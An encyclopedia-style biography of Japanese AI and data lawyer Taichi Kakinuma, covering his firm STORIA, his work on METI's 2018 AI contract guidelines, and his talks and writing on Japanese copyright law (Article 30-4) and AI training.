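# Taichi Kakinuma, Japanese lawyer for AI and data

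## Legal career, the founding of STORIA and the move into AI law

Taichi Kakinuma (柿沼太一) is a Japanese lawyer who advises companies that develop artificial intelligence. He is a partner at STORIA, a law firm with offices in Kobe and Tokyo. He served on the committee for the contract guidelines on AI and data that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published in 2018. He also speaks and writes about how copyright law applies to machine learning.

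His field exists because of how developers build AI systems. A developer gathers text, images or measurements, prepares them as a training dataset, and runs a learning procedure on it to produce a trained model. Other people often have a claim on that material. A publisher may own the copyright in the text, or a manufacturer may have supplied its factory records under a contract that limits their use. A lawyer for an AI vendor, a company that develops AI software for clients and often with their data, therefore needs to know both copyright and contract law, and to have some idea of what the engineers are doing with the files.

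In August 2026 STORIA Law Office's English site listed Kakinuma and Kenji Sugiura as the firm's two partners. Waseda University's *スタートアップとＡＩ（知財・法務）* (2024), a notice announcing his January 2025 lecture on start-ups and AI, lists him as a director of the Database Society of Japan since August 2020 and of the Japan Deep Learning Association since July 2023. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, has chaired the latter since 2017, according to *Yutaka Matsuo*, a profile by Japan's international development agency, JICA. The programme of a Japanese AI research conference for 27 May 2025 included Kakinuma's invited talk *How to read and understand licenses when using open data, etc* (2025), on the terms attached to datasets, model weights and code.

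### Registration in 2000 and the years before STORIA

Kakinuma qualified before Japan introduced its present system of graduate law schools. Kobe University opened its own in April 2004 (神戸大学, 2026). Under the earlier system, candidates passed the national bar examination, trained at the Legal Training and Research Institute of the Supreme Court, and registered with a local bar association to practise. The institute trained both future judges and attorneys. Yasuharu Otawa, for instance, passed the examination in 1996, trained there, sat as a judge for seven years and moved into private practice in 2006.

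Kakinuma registered as an attorney in April 2000, according to the short curriculum vitae in his slides for a March 2019 talk, Kakinuma (2019), *著作権法改正がAI開発に与える「衝撃」* (roughly, "The 'shock' of copyright reform for AI development"). He had therefore passed the bar examination and completed his legal training by then. He belongs to the bar association of Hyogo, the prefecture whose capital is Kobe, and Waseda gives his registration number as 27255. Neither his slides nor the profiles from Waseda and STORIA give his university, the year he passed the examination or his training cohort.

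Kakinuma's curriculum vitae gives no dates between April 2000 and March 2015, and it names no employer, city or case for those almost fifteen years. STORIA Law Office describes the experience behind his practice only by type, as "numerous copyright-related cases" and work as a consultant to businesses. The firm gives no dates for either, so some of that experience may come from after 2015. It is unclear whether he spent the earlier years in someone else's office or his own.

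Kakinuma is also a Small and Medium Enterprise Management Consultant (*chūshō kigyō shindanshi*), a national qualification for people who advise smaller companies on how to run their business. Lawyers don't need it to practise, and it is uncommon among copyright lawyers. It is relevant to his later work because an AI contract is largely a business bargain, in which the parties have to decide who pays if the model performs badly, who may reuse it for other customers, and what the client's data was worth. STORIA credits the qualification and his consulting experience with giving him a "deep familiarity" with company management, though the firm is promoting its own partner.

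### The founding of STORIA and the turn to AI

Kakinuma set up STORIA in March 2015 in Sannomiya, the commercial centre of Kobe. He does not mention co-founders in his slides. The firm says that Sugiura, now a partner, worked in a company before he registered as a lawyer, but not whether he was at STORIA from the start.

The first entry on AI in Kakinuma's chronology is for October 2016, a year and a half later, when he began actively publishing information on the subject. By early 2019, he writes, this had led to consultations and retainer agreements with a range of AI companies in the automotive, medical, factory and web businesses. He opened the Tokyo office in December 2017. By then he was also a member of the METI committee, on which he served until March 2018.

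Kakinuma's wording suggests that the publishing brought in the clients, and that may well be true. A lawyer in a regional city who explains a new subject in public, before many colleagues have taken it up, gives companies a reason to call. But the evidence is one line of self-introduction, which contains no names or numbers and was written for an audience that included possible clients. Demand for this sort of advice was probably growing anyway as companies took up machine learning, and a seat on a ministry's committee also makes a lawyer better known. The dates fit all of these explanations. They show only that he had a firm, and some years of copyright work, before he had an AI practice.

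Kakinuma says which month he began to publish, but not why. The subject was close to his earlier work. Preparing a training dataset usually involves copying, which copyright law regulates when the material is someone's drawing or article. Kakinuma had handled copyright disputes for content companies, so he already knew the statute that AI developers would soon have to deal with. His management training would have helped with contracts between vendors and clients. This explanation is inferred from his qualifications, though, and he may have started by chance, for example because one client asked an unusual question.

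Kakinuma has since changed how he describes his practice. In 2019 he listed AI, IT, intellectual property and ventures as his main areas. By the end of 2024, Waseda's notice listed start-up law, AI and data law, and healthcare law, and he was retained counsel to many start-ups in AI, biotechnology, medicine, manufacturing and platform businesses. Intellectual property is no longer listed separately, though it remains part of his work and was the subject of the Waseda lecture. He now presents himself more by type of client and industry than by branch of law.

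The lecture's outline gives a fair idea of what such clients ask. Kakinuma was to cover the intellectual property issues a young company faces when it brings AI into its business, how to protect what it develops, and which contract terms to watch when, for example, another company commissions it to build an AI system.

### What STORIA does

STORIA Law Office, which calls itself a "niche law firm", handles copyright and patents and advises AI businesses, web services and apps, and ventures in manufacturing, medicine and healthcare, including university spin-offs. Much of its work is as outside counsel, answering questions as they come up for companies with a small legal department or none. Its clients range from start-ups to companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and most are in Tokyo and the Osaka–Kobe area. The firm's English site lists six lawyers, two of them partners.

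The two partners' practices overlap, as both act for AI vendors. Kakinuma's profile lists copyright first and also names small and medium-sized manufacturers and content production companies as clients. Sugiura's focuses on internet businesses. He drafts terms of use, works on payment schemes and the Payment Services Act, and advises on games, entertainment, apps and data businesses. An AI start-up that sells through a website could fit either practice.

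STORIA has also given legal advice to Kobe City on two programmes, one to attract companies from overseas and one to support start-ups. The firm gives no dates or details, so the scale of that work is unclear, but it fits with the firm's international practice, which includes drafting English-language agreements, helping foreign companies set up in Japan and representing them in disputes. An English article on the firm's site discusses which country's copyright law governs a given act, a question on which its writer says requests for advice are frequent. AI developers face this question early, since their staff, their servers and the owners of their data can easily be in three different countries.

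The firm describes Kakinuma as "one of Japan's foremost experts on AI-related legal issues" and a much sought-after speaker. This reads as marketing copy, and fairly old copy, since the same paragraph presents him as a member of the METI committee without noting that his term ended in March 2018.

Better evidence of his standing comes from outside his firm. In 2021 he won the Grand Prix for intellectual property experts in the second IP BASE Award. The Japan Patent Office hosts the prize, according to *特許庁の知財アワード「第6回 IP BASE AWARD」* (2025), an announcement from Kadokawa ASCII Research Laboratories, which administers it. The rules for the next round (IP BASE, 2021) reserve the category for patent attorneys, lawyers and in-house specialists who actively support start-ups and contribute to their intellectual property strategy, with one Grand Prix in each category. If the same rules applied in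 his round, the judges chose him for his work with start-ups. The prize does not measure expertise in AI law as such, so it does little to support the firm's larger claim.

### The doctorate at Kobe University

About two decades into practice, Kakinuma took a doctorate in law at Kobe University. He described the experience in a long post, which the law faculty later republished on its site with his consent. He wrote the post on 1 April, after the degree ceremony on 24 March, but did not give the year. He wrote that twenty years had passed since he became a lawyer, which suggests 2020 or later, counting from April 2000. He did not give the title of his thesis, so it is unclear from the post whether the thesis was about AI.

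He studied in the faculty's Top Lawyers Program, a course for practising lawyers, and chose its intellectual property track. The track had four subjects: litigation, contracts, entertainment law, and a seminar on court decisions. Makoto Hattori and colleagues from the firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama taught litigation and contracts, and lawyers from two firms with well-known entertainment practices taught entertainment law. Kakinuma valued the practitioners' classes because they dealt with problems that come up in practice and that no book covers, and because the lecturers described how they had struggled to find answers. Classes had about five students, and he could ask as many questions as he liked. By his own account he asked many, including some he had wondered about for years and never found discussed in print.

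In the seminar, each student analysed a judgment and presented it to the group. One of the judgments Kakinuma analysed was the Intellectual Property High Court's October 2017 decision in the Stella McCartney case. He went to the Tokyo District Court to read the file. He admits he had not done this kind of exercise for a long time.

The post is partly advice to other lawyers on whether they could manage the course alongside a job. Kakinuma thinks that collecting the credits is just about possible, since each class meets once a week, but nearly pointless without preparation and review. His own routine was to read the handout in advance, catch up quickly on the background law and draw up a list of questions, then to go back over his notes afterwards. (Not much stuck, he jokes, perhaps because of his age.)

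Kakinuma estimates that he spent well over 200 hours writing the thesis. He found that odd half-hours between client work were of little use because he needed long unbroken stretches, which his colleagues and family made room for. Spread over a year, 200 hours is about four hours a week, on top of classes, reading and a full caseload.

Kakinuma met his two supervisors, Ryo Shimanami and Takeshi Maeda, once a month. He would bring a draft and a line of argument, face heavy criticism on points he had not considered, and start again. He reckons that he took three steps forward between meetings and two to four steps back in each one. Shimanami liked to open by remarking on how much progress he had made, but Kakinuma learned not to relax, because the criticism that followed usually undid that progress. When he asked whether he could really finish within a year, both professors replied that there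 was no question that he would.

The account is unusually frank about the cost, and its picture of the supervision is believable partly because it does not flatter him. It is, however, a recommendation, and the faculty had an obvious interest in reprinting it. The supervisors were also well placed to test a copyright lawyer. Both examined Suzuki (2022), *著作者人格権の再構成*, a Kobe doctoral thesis on authors' moral rights in the internet age. Shimanami has since taken a leading part in discussions on AI and copyright at Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs. In September 2026 he told Kansai Television, in *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI*, that something has gone wrong with a legal system if creative workers cannot make a living under it, and that overly strong rights could kill off a useful technology.

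## The METI contract guidelines and other committee work

Kakinuma's best-documented public work is his membership of the working group for METI's contract guidelines. METI issued the guidelines on 15 June 2018, according to the law firm Jones Day's *METI Issues Contract Guidance On Utilization Of AI And Data*. They have two parts. The data part covers contracts under which companies supply, create or share data. The AI part, which Kakinuma worked on, covers contracts to develop and use software built with machine learning.

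### Kakinuma's seat on the working group

METI ran a study group on the guidelines, with a working group under it. The credits in the AI part of METI's *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン* (2018) list Kakinuma as one of seven members of the working group's AI team, which consisted of six lawyers and a patent attorney. Shinnosuke Fukuoka of the law firm Nishimura & Asahi headed the team.

It is unclear whether Kakinuma also sat on the main study group. In his 2019 slides, he says he was a member of a committee on "data contract guidelines" until March 2018, but this could be either body. Fukuoka seems to have sat on both, since Nishimura & Asahi (2018) announced his appointment to the review committee itself.

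The credits do not show which of the seven wrote which parts, so they cannot be used to attribute any particular passage to Kakinuma. Nishimura & Asahi's *Contract Guidance on the Utilization of AI and Data* (2019) is just as general about another team member, Gai Matsushita, who "contributed to" the report. If Kakinuma's own dates are right, he left about three months before publication and may not have worked on the last revisions. He later explained the AI part under his own name in *AIビジネスの最前線からお送りする「AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン(AI編)」の概説* (2019), a 15-page overview for the Japan Intellectual Property Association's journal.

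### Why these contracts were hard to write

In conventional software development, engineers turn rules into code, so the client and the developer can agree beforehand on what the program will do. In machine learning, a vendor trains a model on a limited set of data and hopes that the patterns it learns will hold for new data. They may not hold if conditions in use differ from those in the training data, or if an event is so rare that the data hardly contains it. When a model performs poorly, engineers often cannot tell whether the data, the training settings or a bug caused the problem.

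STORIA's *8 Points about AI Development Agreements* explains that neither the vendor nor the client knows whether the project will succeed. So the usual approach in contracts, making the party that knows more about such a risk responsible for it, doesn't work well here.

The law also left much unsettled. Data is intangible, so under Japan's Civil Code nobody can own it the way they own a machine. Unless copyright, trade secret or personal information law applies, anyone with access to the data may use it, and a company that wants to prevent this has to do so by contract. The vendor that writes a program normally holds the copyright at first. But a trained model also contains trained parameters, the numbers that the learning procedure adjusts, and in 2018 there was no settled view on whether copyright covers them, though METI thought it probably does not.

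The client and the vendor each had a plausible claim to the model. The client had paid for it and supplied the data, often at some cost, and did not want competitors to benefit. The vendor had done the technical work and wanted to offer the model to other customers. METI reported that negotiations could stall over ownership, and that the stronger party sometimes imposed all-or-nothing terms.

### Four stages and their contracts

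METI's answer to the uncertainty was to split a project into stages with a separate contract for each.

| Stage | Purpose | Usual result | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | See from a sample of data whether a model is feasible | Report | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Proof of concept | Test whether the client's data can give the accuracy it wants | Report or pilot model | Pilot agreement |
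| Development | Produce the trained model | Trained model | Software development agreement |
| Additional training | Train the delivered model further on new data | Retrained model | Maintenance, support or new development agreement |

The parties do not fix the specification at the start, and no master agreement binds them to the whole project. If the pilot goes badly, they can stop and lose only the cost of the pilot. METI conceded that staged development was not new and that the boundaries between stages are loose, since a proof of concept may run several times or merge with the assessment. STORIA goes further and says that there need not be exactly four stages, as long as the parties proceed step by step and can stop when success looks impossible.

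METI supplied model contracts for the first three stages, totaling almost sixty pages. Its 2007 model contracts for software had assumed large companies of equal bargaining power and important core systems. The AI versions were for companies of any size, and METI tried to keep them simple because small firms may have no legal staff.

METI preferred a quasi-mandate (*jun-inin*) for every stage, under which the vendor promises to do the work with professional care. The alternative in Japanese law is a contract for work (*ukeoi*), under which the vendor promises a finished product and is liable for defects. It is hard for a vendor to promise a finished model when it cannot know what the model will do.

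According to STORIA's explanation, the question its writer hears most often at seminars is why a client should pay a large sum with no assurance of performance. The explanation offers two answers, both taken from the guidelines. The vendor can guarantee a result on a fixed set of test data that it did not use in training, provided that data resembles what the model will handle in use. Or the parties can choose the kind of quasi-mandate that ties payment to a result, so that the vendor earns an agreed sum when the model reaches a certain score. Neither option guarantees performance on unseen data, which is what the client really wants, but either is much better than no assurance.

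### Rights, conditions of use and liability

METI advised the parties to focus less on who owns the model than on what each may do with it. A contract can give the vendor the rights but bar it for a time from serving the client's competitors, or give the client the rights and let the vendor use what it needs for its business. The terms to settle include the purpose and length of use, whether a party may modify the model or pass it on, and how to share any profit. METI's main criterion was each side's contribution, which included the value of the data and know-how it brought, the labour and money it spent, and the price paid.

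This is sensible advice, but it depends on both sides having some bargaining power. For cases where one side lacks it, METI pointed to competition law. A client that uses its stronger position to take the vendor's rights or forbid reuse, without paying for the concession, may be abusing a superior bargaining position. A separate and adequate payment generally removes the problem.

If the contract doesn't cover the vendor's liability, it depends on the level of service the vendor implicitly promised, judged by the project's purpose, the vendor's skill and the price. METI doubted that this would often include a promise about performance on unseen data. Even if the vendor did break a promise, it may be impossible to establish fault and causation. The client will therefore probably bear the loss unless the contract shifts it to the vendor.

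METI did not treat this as a general excuse for vendors. The parties may still tie payment to results, adjust the price to the risk or drop the project, and METI warned them not to treat "AI" as a magic word. A trained model alone is not a "product" under Japan's Product Liability Act because it is intangible. But if a manufacturer builds the model into a machine, the manufacturer can be liable for injuries the machine causes to outsiders, and may then seek to recover what it paid from the vendor.

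### A worked example

In one of METI's examples, a machine maker wants a model to find scratches on its products. The data might come from cameras and other sensors on the production line.

During the assessment, the maker gives the vendor a data sample under a non-disclosure agreement. It must also define success, since METI leaves the business goal to the client. The vendor reports whether the data looks good enough to continue.

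During the proof of concept, the vendor trains a first model on images taken in ideal conditions. The manufacturer wants to try it on the factory floor, where the images are noisier, but the vendor does not want to give away its know-how by handing over an unfinished model. METI suggests that the manufacturer accept a duty of confidentiality and use the model only for evaluation. Alternatively, the parties can sign a contract for the pilot alone, with a licence limited to evaluation.

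The development contract is harder to negotiate. The maker asks for a guaranteed detection rate. The vendor refuses to guarantee a rate for future products but could guarantee one for a fixed set of test images. The maker would normally prepare that set at its own expense, because only the maker can judge whether the images reflect the risks to its business.

The maker also worries that the finished model contains information about its factory, so it wants to stop the vendor from reusing the model. METI lists three possible terms. The maker could take all the rights and permit no reuse, or license the vendor for limited purposes. The third option lets the vendor reuse the model within limits but bars it, for a fixed period, from competing with the maker through certain named rivals. METI offers the third option as a way to break a deadlock. It leaves the vendor most of its market and protects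 the maker where a leak would do the most harm.

The non-disclosure agreement may not settle this. Such agreements usually forbid the vendor to use the images for any other purpose, but in a similar case about surveillance equipment, METI reasoned that trained parameters are different data from the images used to train them, so a vendor that trains the parameters further for another customer is not using the images. A ban on using the model also does not automatically stop the vendor from distilling it, which means training a new model on the first one's inputs and outputs. The maker has to write restrictions on both further training and distillation into the contract.

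Even then it may never learn of a breach, because the retraining happens on the vendor's computers. METI therefore suggests restricting something visible from outside, such as supply to competitors, as far as competition law allows.

If the maker expects its products to change, it may want to retrain the model itself, which requires a licence for the vendor's training program. A vendor that makes its money from maintenance has good reason to refuse the licence or charge heavily for it.

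### JEITA's comments on the draft

The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) sent METI ten comments on the draft, six of them on the AI part. In the first, JEITA asked METI to state that the guidelines do not restrict freedom of contract. The data part already had such a passage, and JEITA feared that readers might misunderstand the AI part without one. The data part still has the passage in METI's *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン 1.1版* (2019). The final AI part also contains the statement, next to a reminder that the text is not binding.

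METI's final wording also matches three other requests. A remark about easing clients' worries now covers only worries about secrecy, almost exactly as JEITA proposed, and the text presents payment terms as a way to balance both sides rather than only to motivate the vendor. The third change matters more because it affects the machine maker above. METI's draft warned that a ban on other uses of raw data might imply a tacit ban on reusing the trained parameters. JEITA objected that companies did not generally read contracts that way and that the warning fit poorly with another passage in the draft. METI dropped the warning, so a client that says nothing about reuse is in a weaker position under the final text than under the draft.

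JEITA's remaining two comments had less effect. It doubted that an early-stage evaluation could support a promise about the final model, and wanted such promises tied to stated technical conditions. METI kept its own sentence but placed the promise in the development stage and explained in a footnote that it meant newly prepared test data. JEITA also challenged the claim that fault and causation are often unclear. It thought the claim might deter clients from signing and asked METI to describe the clear cases too. METI kept the claim in that passage but acknowledged in a footnote elsewhere in the final text that engineers can sometimes trace poor accuracy to a cause such as wrongly labelled data.

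These matches do not prove that JEITA alone brought about the changes, as others may have raised the same points, but the near-identical wording on secrecy makes its influence likely there. JEITA's other four comments concerned the data part. In one, it questioned METI's statement that companies commonly reserve the right to claim losses above an agreed sum of damages.

### Version 1.1, the 2025 checklist and later committees

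METI issued version 1.1 in December 2019. Its revision history lists changes only to the data part, mainly to fit new guidance on "limited provision data". This is a category of commercially shared data that a 2018 amendment to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects against wrongful acquisition and use. The appendix to the government's later AI Guidelines for Business, available in English from the communications ministry (MIC), has a section on precautions for using METI's contract guidelines.

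By then the typical AI contract had changed. The 2018 text was written mostly for cases where a client commissions a model and negotiates over it. According to the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (2025), generative AI spread rapidly from about 2022, and many companies with little knowledge of AI or law began to consider using it. METI responded on 18 February 2025 with *AIの利用・開発に関する契約チェックリスト*, a checklist that such companies can use to review their contracts.

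The checklist covers a customer's inputs to a service separately from the service's outputs. For inputs, it distinguishes between providers that train AI on them for general purposes, those that do so only as far as the customer's own service requires, and those that do not train on them at all. It also covers personal data sent abroad, security, audits, log retention and changes to the provider's terms. It still covers commissioned development, but much of it is for customers reading terms that someone else wrote.

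Matsushita, from the 2018 AI team, was a chief drafter of the checklist, according to Nishimura & Asahi's *Checklist for Contracts Regarding AI Utilization and Development* (2025). He also chaired the study group behind it. The group's six-member roster includes one other lawyer from the 2018 team, but not Kakinuma. The March 2026 roster of the committee on the AI Guidelines for Business, IPA's *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 委員名簿* (2026), lists Fukuoka but not Kakinuma.

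Kakinuma's other confirmed posts are directorships at the Database Society of Japan and the Japan Deep Learning Association. The Deep Learning Association's lawyer on the 2026 committee is one of Kakinuma's colleagues at the association.

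## The 2019 talk on copyright law and AI training

On 6 March 2019, Kakinuma gave a talk on the "shock" of copyright reform at the second Automatic Translation Symposium in Tokyo. The reform had taken effect nine weeks earlier. The communications ministry hosted the symposium with the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research institute. More than 300 people attended, according to NICT's annual report.

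The hosts wanted to publicise their Translation Bank. Since September 2017 it had collected texts and their translations from ministries, local governments and companies, so that NICT could train translation software on the paired sentences. Masao Utiyama of NICT reported on the event in the journal of the Asia-Pacific Association for Machine Translation, AAMT (2019). He wrote that the speaker before Kakinuma came from the drug company AstraZeneca, which had given the bank a million sentence pairs. People at such an event had a practical interest in who may copy text for training and who may share the copies.

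### Sorting data by type and source

Kakinuma began with two questions for sorting raw data. A developer should first ask what kind of data it is, to see whether a statute restricts its use, and then how it was obtained, to see whether a contract does. His slides apply these questions to three projects.

In the first example, a developer uses financial figures that a public body has put online without special terms to train a model that predicts the Nikkei share index. Nobody holds rights in the figures because they are facts, and the developer has not agreed to any terms, so neither law nor contract prevents the training.

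The second developer buys Osamu Tezuka's manga from a second-hand bookshop, scans them and trains a model to draw characters in Tezuka's style. The manga are protected by copyright, and the purchase contract doesn't cover the use of data, so the developer has only copyright law to deal with.

The third developer wants the same model but buys the manga from Amazon's Kindle store. Kakinuma treats the purchase as including a data use agreement, so the developer must comply with both copyright law and the agreement. The pictures are identical in the two cases, so a developer who looked only at the content would miss the additional obligation.

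### Article 30-4 and former article 47-7

Kakinuma then turned to MakeGirls.moe, a website that generated pictures of anime girls. Its makers had apparently trained their model on character art from Getchu, a site that carried images from games. He listed four legal questions about the site and answered only one, whether training on the pictures without permission would infringe copyright. The other three were who owns the model, who has rights in the pictures it generates, and what follows if a generated picture happens to resemble one in the training data.

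Without an exception, the answer would be yes. Downloading a picture reproduces it, and Kakinuma classed the reformatting that follows as adaptation. Training usually involves further copies, although he noted that the learning itself is not legally a use of the work. Masahiro Kurita (2025), a law professor at Nagoya University, gives much the same account in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利*, adding that whether the training step makes copies depends on the method.

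The exception is Article 30-4, which lets anyone use a work in any manner, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses or to let others enjoy them. It gives data analysis as an example, defined as extracting information from many works or a large amount of other data and comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing it. A proviso excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

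The theory behind this is that copyright protects the money people pay to read, watch or listen. Kakinuma took it from a report that a government copyright committee published in April 2017, and set it out in STORIA's *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning* before the reform took effect. A work can have other economic value, for instance as material for software testing or AI development, but in his account the Copyright Act does not reserve that value to the owner. Kurita points out that the drafters justified the exception on the grounds that such uses normally do the owner no harm, rather than directly by the benefits of AI.

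The reform had begun in July 2015 with a call for suggestions on which uses of works the law should make easier, and the call drew 112 requests, according to *柔軟な権利制限規定について* (2019) by Takeshi Maeda, one of Kakinuma's two doctoral supervisors. The cabinet sent a bill to the Diet on 23 February 2018, and it became law on 18 May, according to *著作権法の一部を改正する法律（平成30年改正）の概要* (2018) in the intellectual property journal *知財ぷりずむ*.

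Japan already had an exception for data analysis, former article 47-7, which covered commercial work. In 2017 the copyright scholar Tatsuhiro Ueno called the country a "paradise for machine learning" because of this exception. Kakinuma wrote that seminar audiences were always astonished when he told them about it.

Kurita identifies three changes in wording. The old article covered only "statistical" analysis "by means of a computer". Article 30-4 drops both limits, so it can also cover a person labelling pictures by hand. The third change, which mattered most for the talk, allows a developer to use the works in any manner, rather than only record and adapt them.

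### Four cases before and after the reform

Kakinuma showed the effect with four cases, which he fitted to his audience by using text from the web and translation software.

| What the developer does | Until the end of 2018 | From 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a training dataset from web text, trains a translation model and sells the model | Lawful | Lawful |
| Builds a training dataset from web text and publishes it or sells it to the public | Unlawful | Lawful |
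| Sells the training dataset together with the model trained on it | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Joins a community whose members each build datasets from web text and share them | Unlawful | Lawful |

The first row shows that commercial AI training was already lawful before the reform. The reform allowed trade in training datasets. Kakinuma's article explains why the old law had prevented this. Former article 47-7 did not mention distribution. Another provision let people pass on copies made under certain exceptions, but it did not list article 47-7. He therefore reads the old law as requiring one business to do everything from collecting the data to training the model. Selling to a specific third person might have been allowed, but it was unclear who counted as one, and the courts had interpreted the concept very narrowly.

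This reading of the text is fairly secure. Government bodies had pointed out the same gap in 2017, and "in any manner" is a natural way to close it. A month earlier, in *The use of copyrighted works in data sets for machine learning*, Shinnosuke Fukuoka (2019), who had headed the AI team for the METI guidelines, also expected developers to make more use of copyright works in Japan. But he too mentioned remaining uncertainties, and Kakinuma cited no court decision for the right-hand column.

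The last case most resembles the Translation Bank, but the bank relied on donated translations, while the members of Kakinuma's community collect text without asking its owners.

In the panel discussion after the talks, a speaker said that drug companies generally cannot share data for AI. Kakinuma replied that in his own practice, one client usually works with one developer. He saw the difficulty as recovering the cost of producing the data, and thought that exclusive rights to a model for a limited time might become a common solution.

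### Contracts, databases and the proviso

The slides give three cautions about the new freedom. First, a valid contract still binds the developer, so someone who trains on Kindle manga may break the terms of sale even where article 30-4 applies. According to Kurita, the usual view is that such a developer is liable for breach of contract but does not infringe copyright. The difference matters because infringement can be a crime and a contract binds only the parties to it.

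Developers also may not use databases compiled for data analysis without permission. Otherwise, a company that sells training data could lose its market to the first customer who copied the data. Former article 47-7 expressly excluded these databases. Article 30-4 does not mention them, but according to Kakinuma's article, a senior official of the Agency for Cultural Affairs told a Diet committee in April 2018 that the proviso would cover them. Kurita reports no dispute on the point.

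Kakinuma's last caution concerns the proviso. His example is a seller who digitises all of Tezuka's manga and offers the files, unchanged, as a "dataset for generating Tezuka-style characters". The article gives a similar example and explains the objection that a buyer could use the files for training but could also simply read them. His 2023 article discusses whether the proviso covers much more than this.

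Another limit, that the purpose must not be enjoyment, has become more important since the talk. Kakinuma quoted this condition, but his slides treat a project as safe once it counts as data analysis. Some scholars, including Yasuyuki Echi, still read the article that way. Others, including Kurita, hold that a developer can have two purposes at once, and that the exception does not apply if one of them is enjoyment. Kurita argues that a developer who trains a model to produce pictures closely resembling a particular work needs the owner's permission. He gives the example of low-rank adaptation, a way of adjusting an existing model with a few dozen images, where asking the owners is not a great burden. He does not count imitating a general style as enjoyment, so the Tezuka-style generator would pass this test unless its maker wanted it to reproduce particular drawings.

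Developers also have to check laws other than copyright. Kakinuma told the panel that Japan's personal information law had not been written with AI in mind, and that this caused problems for medical projects. Web text may also contain sensitive personal information, which a business generally needs consent to collect, and Article 30-4 does not remove that requirement.

### The server's location and the invitation to Japan

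Article 30-4 helps only if Japanese law applies. The law of the place where a work is used generally governs copyright disputes, but Kakinuma told his audience that this place is hard to identify when the use happens over the internet. He said one view is that it is where the server is located. On that view, a person in Japan who downloads data, labels it and trains a model on a server in Japan is covered, but someone who does so on a rented Amazon server abroad is not. On the next slide, he advised in large type, "If you're going to do machine learning, come to Japan (in the physical sense)."

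He was less definite in the earlier article, where he wrote that it is difficult to say which law applies when a person in one country trains AI on a server in another. In the talk, he introduced the idea that server location determines the applicable law as one possible view, but then gave the answer for the Amazon server without reservation, so a listener could easily have thought the question was settled. AAMT's report presents the view as what people generally think.

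His own firm, STORIA, has since described the question as open. Its *Automatic Content Generation AI and Copyright*, written in 2021 or later, considers where the developer and the server are. If both are in Japan, article 30-4 applies. If either is abroad, it is unclear whether the article applies, and the developer runs the risk that it does not.

Yui Matsuura (2025), a patent attorney at Mitsui's research institute, goes further in the developer's favour in *著作権法の視点で考える生成AI*. She argues that Japanese law applies if the training is in substance done in Japan, even if the server is abroad. She cites disputes over intellectual property on the internet, where lawyers now read territorial limits less strictly because an infringer could otherwise escape Japanese rights by moving some of the processing abroad.

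That reasoning is persuasive where it protects owners. It less clearly justifies extending an exception to copies made in another country, and a court there might apply its own law to them anyway. Neither the firm's article nor Matsuura's view, which is a practitioner's opinion and not an official ruling, settles the question. Kakinuma's advice is sounder than his argument for it, since a developer who works in Japan on a Japanese server is covered under all of these views.

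Japanese law applies to AI training in Japan regardless of the copyright owner's nationality. In his article, Kakinuma gives the example of training on Disney's works. A foreign company that trains in Japan can also rely on article 30-4.

At the panel someone asked whether Japanese AI could be used around the world. Kakinuma answered that a model made in Japan could go abroad without difficulty, but that exporting the training dataset might be a problem. His firm later defended the claim about models in an article, arguing that training turns works into parameters and does not normally keep them in recognisable form, so the model is not a derivative of the works and its maker can license it overseas. The argument is weaker for a model that does retain recognisable material. Kurita describes a test, proposed by the scholar Koji Okumura, for whether the developer intended the model to store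 and reproduce a work's expression, so Japanese lawyers at least take that possibility seriously.

### The comparison with Europe and Britain

Kakinuma called the absence of a non-commercial limit the greatest feature of article 30-4. According to his slide, Europe and Britain had similar provisions, but all were restricted to non-commercial purposes.

The talk's account of European law was soon out of date. In April 2019, a month later, the European Union adopted its Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out of it. Article 4 also covers commercial mining, but owners can opt out by reserving their rights, which they must do in machine-readable form for material online. The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to this opt-out in its rules for developers of general-purpose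 AI models.

Japan's law is still more permissive, but for a different reason from the one in the talk. European copyright owners can opt out of having their works used for commercial training, while article 30-4 has no opt-out. Kurita considers adding one as a possible reform but advises against it. He fears that publishers of false information would leave their pages open while others withdrew theirs, so models would be trained on worse material. The server question also matters less after the European change, because a developer training in the EU can now lawfully use works whose owners have not opted out.

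The slide was right about Britain. The exception Britain introduced in 2014 allows copying for text and data analysis only if the research is non-commercial. STORIA's later article gives the same rule, which supports the comparison into the early 2020s but does not establish the law in 2026.

### Talks in 2025

Two later talks have confirmed dates. Waseda scheduled two hours for Kakinuma's lecture on start-ups and AI on 10 January 2025. On 27 May, his talk on open-data licences took the first 40 minutes of a session at the Japanese AI research conference. The programme lists organisers from Sony, the National Institute of Informatics and two universities. One later paper had co-authors from two law firms and the National Museum of Ethnology.

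The May talk discusses the first caution from 2019. Article 30-4 may allow a developer to copy a dataset, but the developer still has to read the dataset's terms.

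## Publications and the 2023 article on generative AI and copyright

In his earlier articles on AI, Kakinuma explained how to apply the new rules in the copyright reform and the METI guidelines. His May 2023 article 生成AIと著作権 ("Generative AI and copyright"), in the intellectual property journal *知財ぷりずむ*, addressed a question those rules had left open.

### The question and the test case

Kakinuma wrote the article when Midjourney, ChatGPT, Bing and Bard were spreading quickly. He addressed only one of the many copyright questions they raised, which was when a use harms the copyright owner so unreasonably that the proviso to article 30-4 excludes it. Under the proviso, this depends on the nature and purpose of the work and on how the developer uses it.

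Kakinuma took his test case from *AI生成物・機械学習と著作権法* (2020), a paper by Yasuyuki Echi (愛知靖之), a law professor at Kyoto University. In the test case, a developer copies every Disney film into a computer, without asking Disney, to train a model that makes new films in Disney's style. The question is whether the proviso applies.

The case is a good test of the proviso because it is extreme. All the material belongs to one company, and the model is meant to produce films that people might watch instead of that company's own. If the proviso covers anything beyond the sale of databases, it may well cover this case.

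### From the database exception to the 2018 Diet answer

Kakinuma starts with former article 47-7, which the Diet added in 2009 because it considered research using data analysis valuable to society. The article's proviso covered only databases compiled for data analysis, which companies were already supplying under contract, according to a commentary Kakinuma cites.

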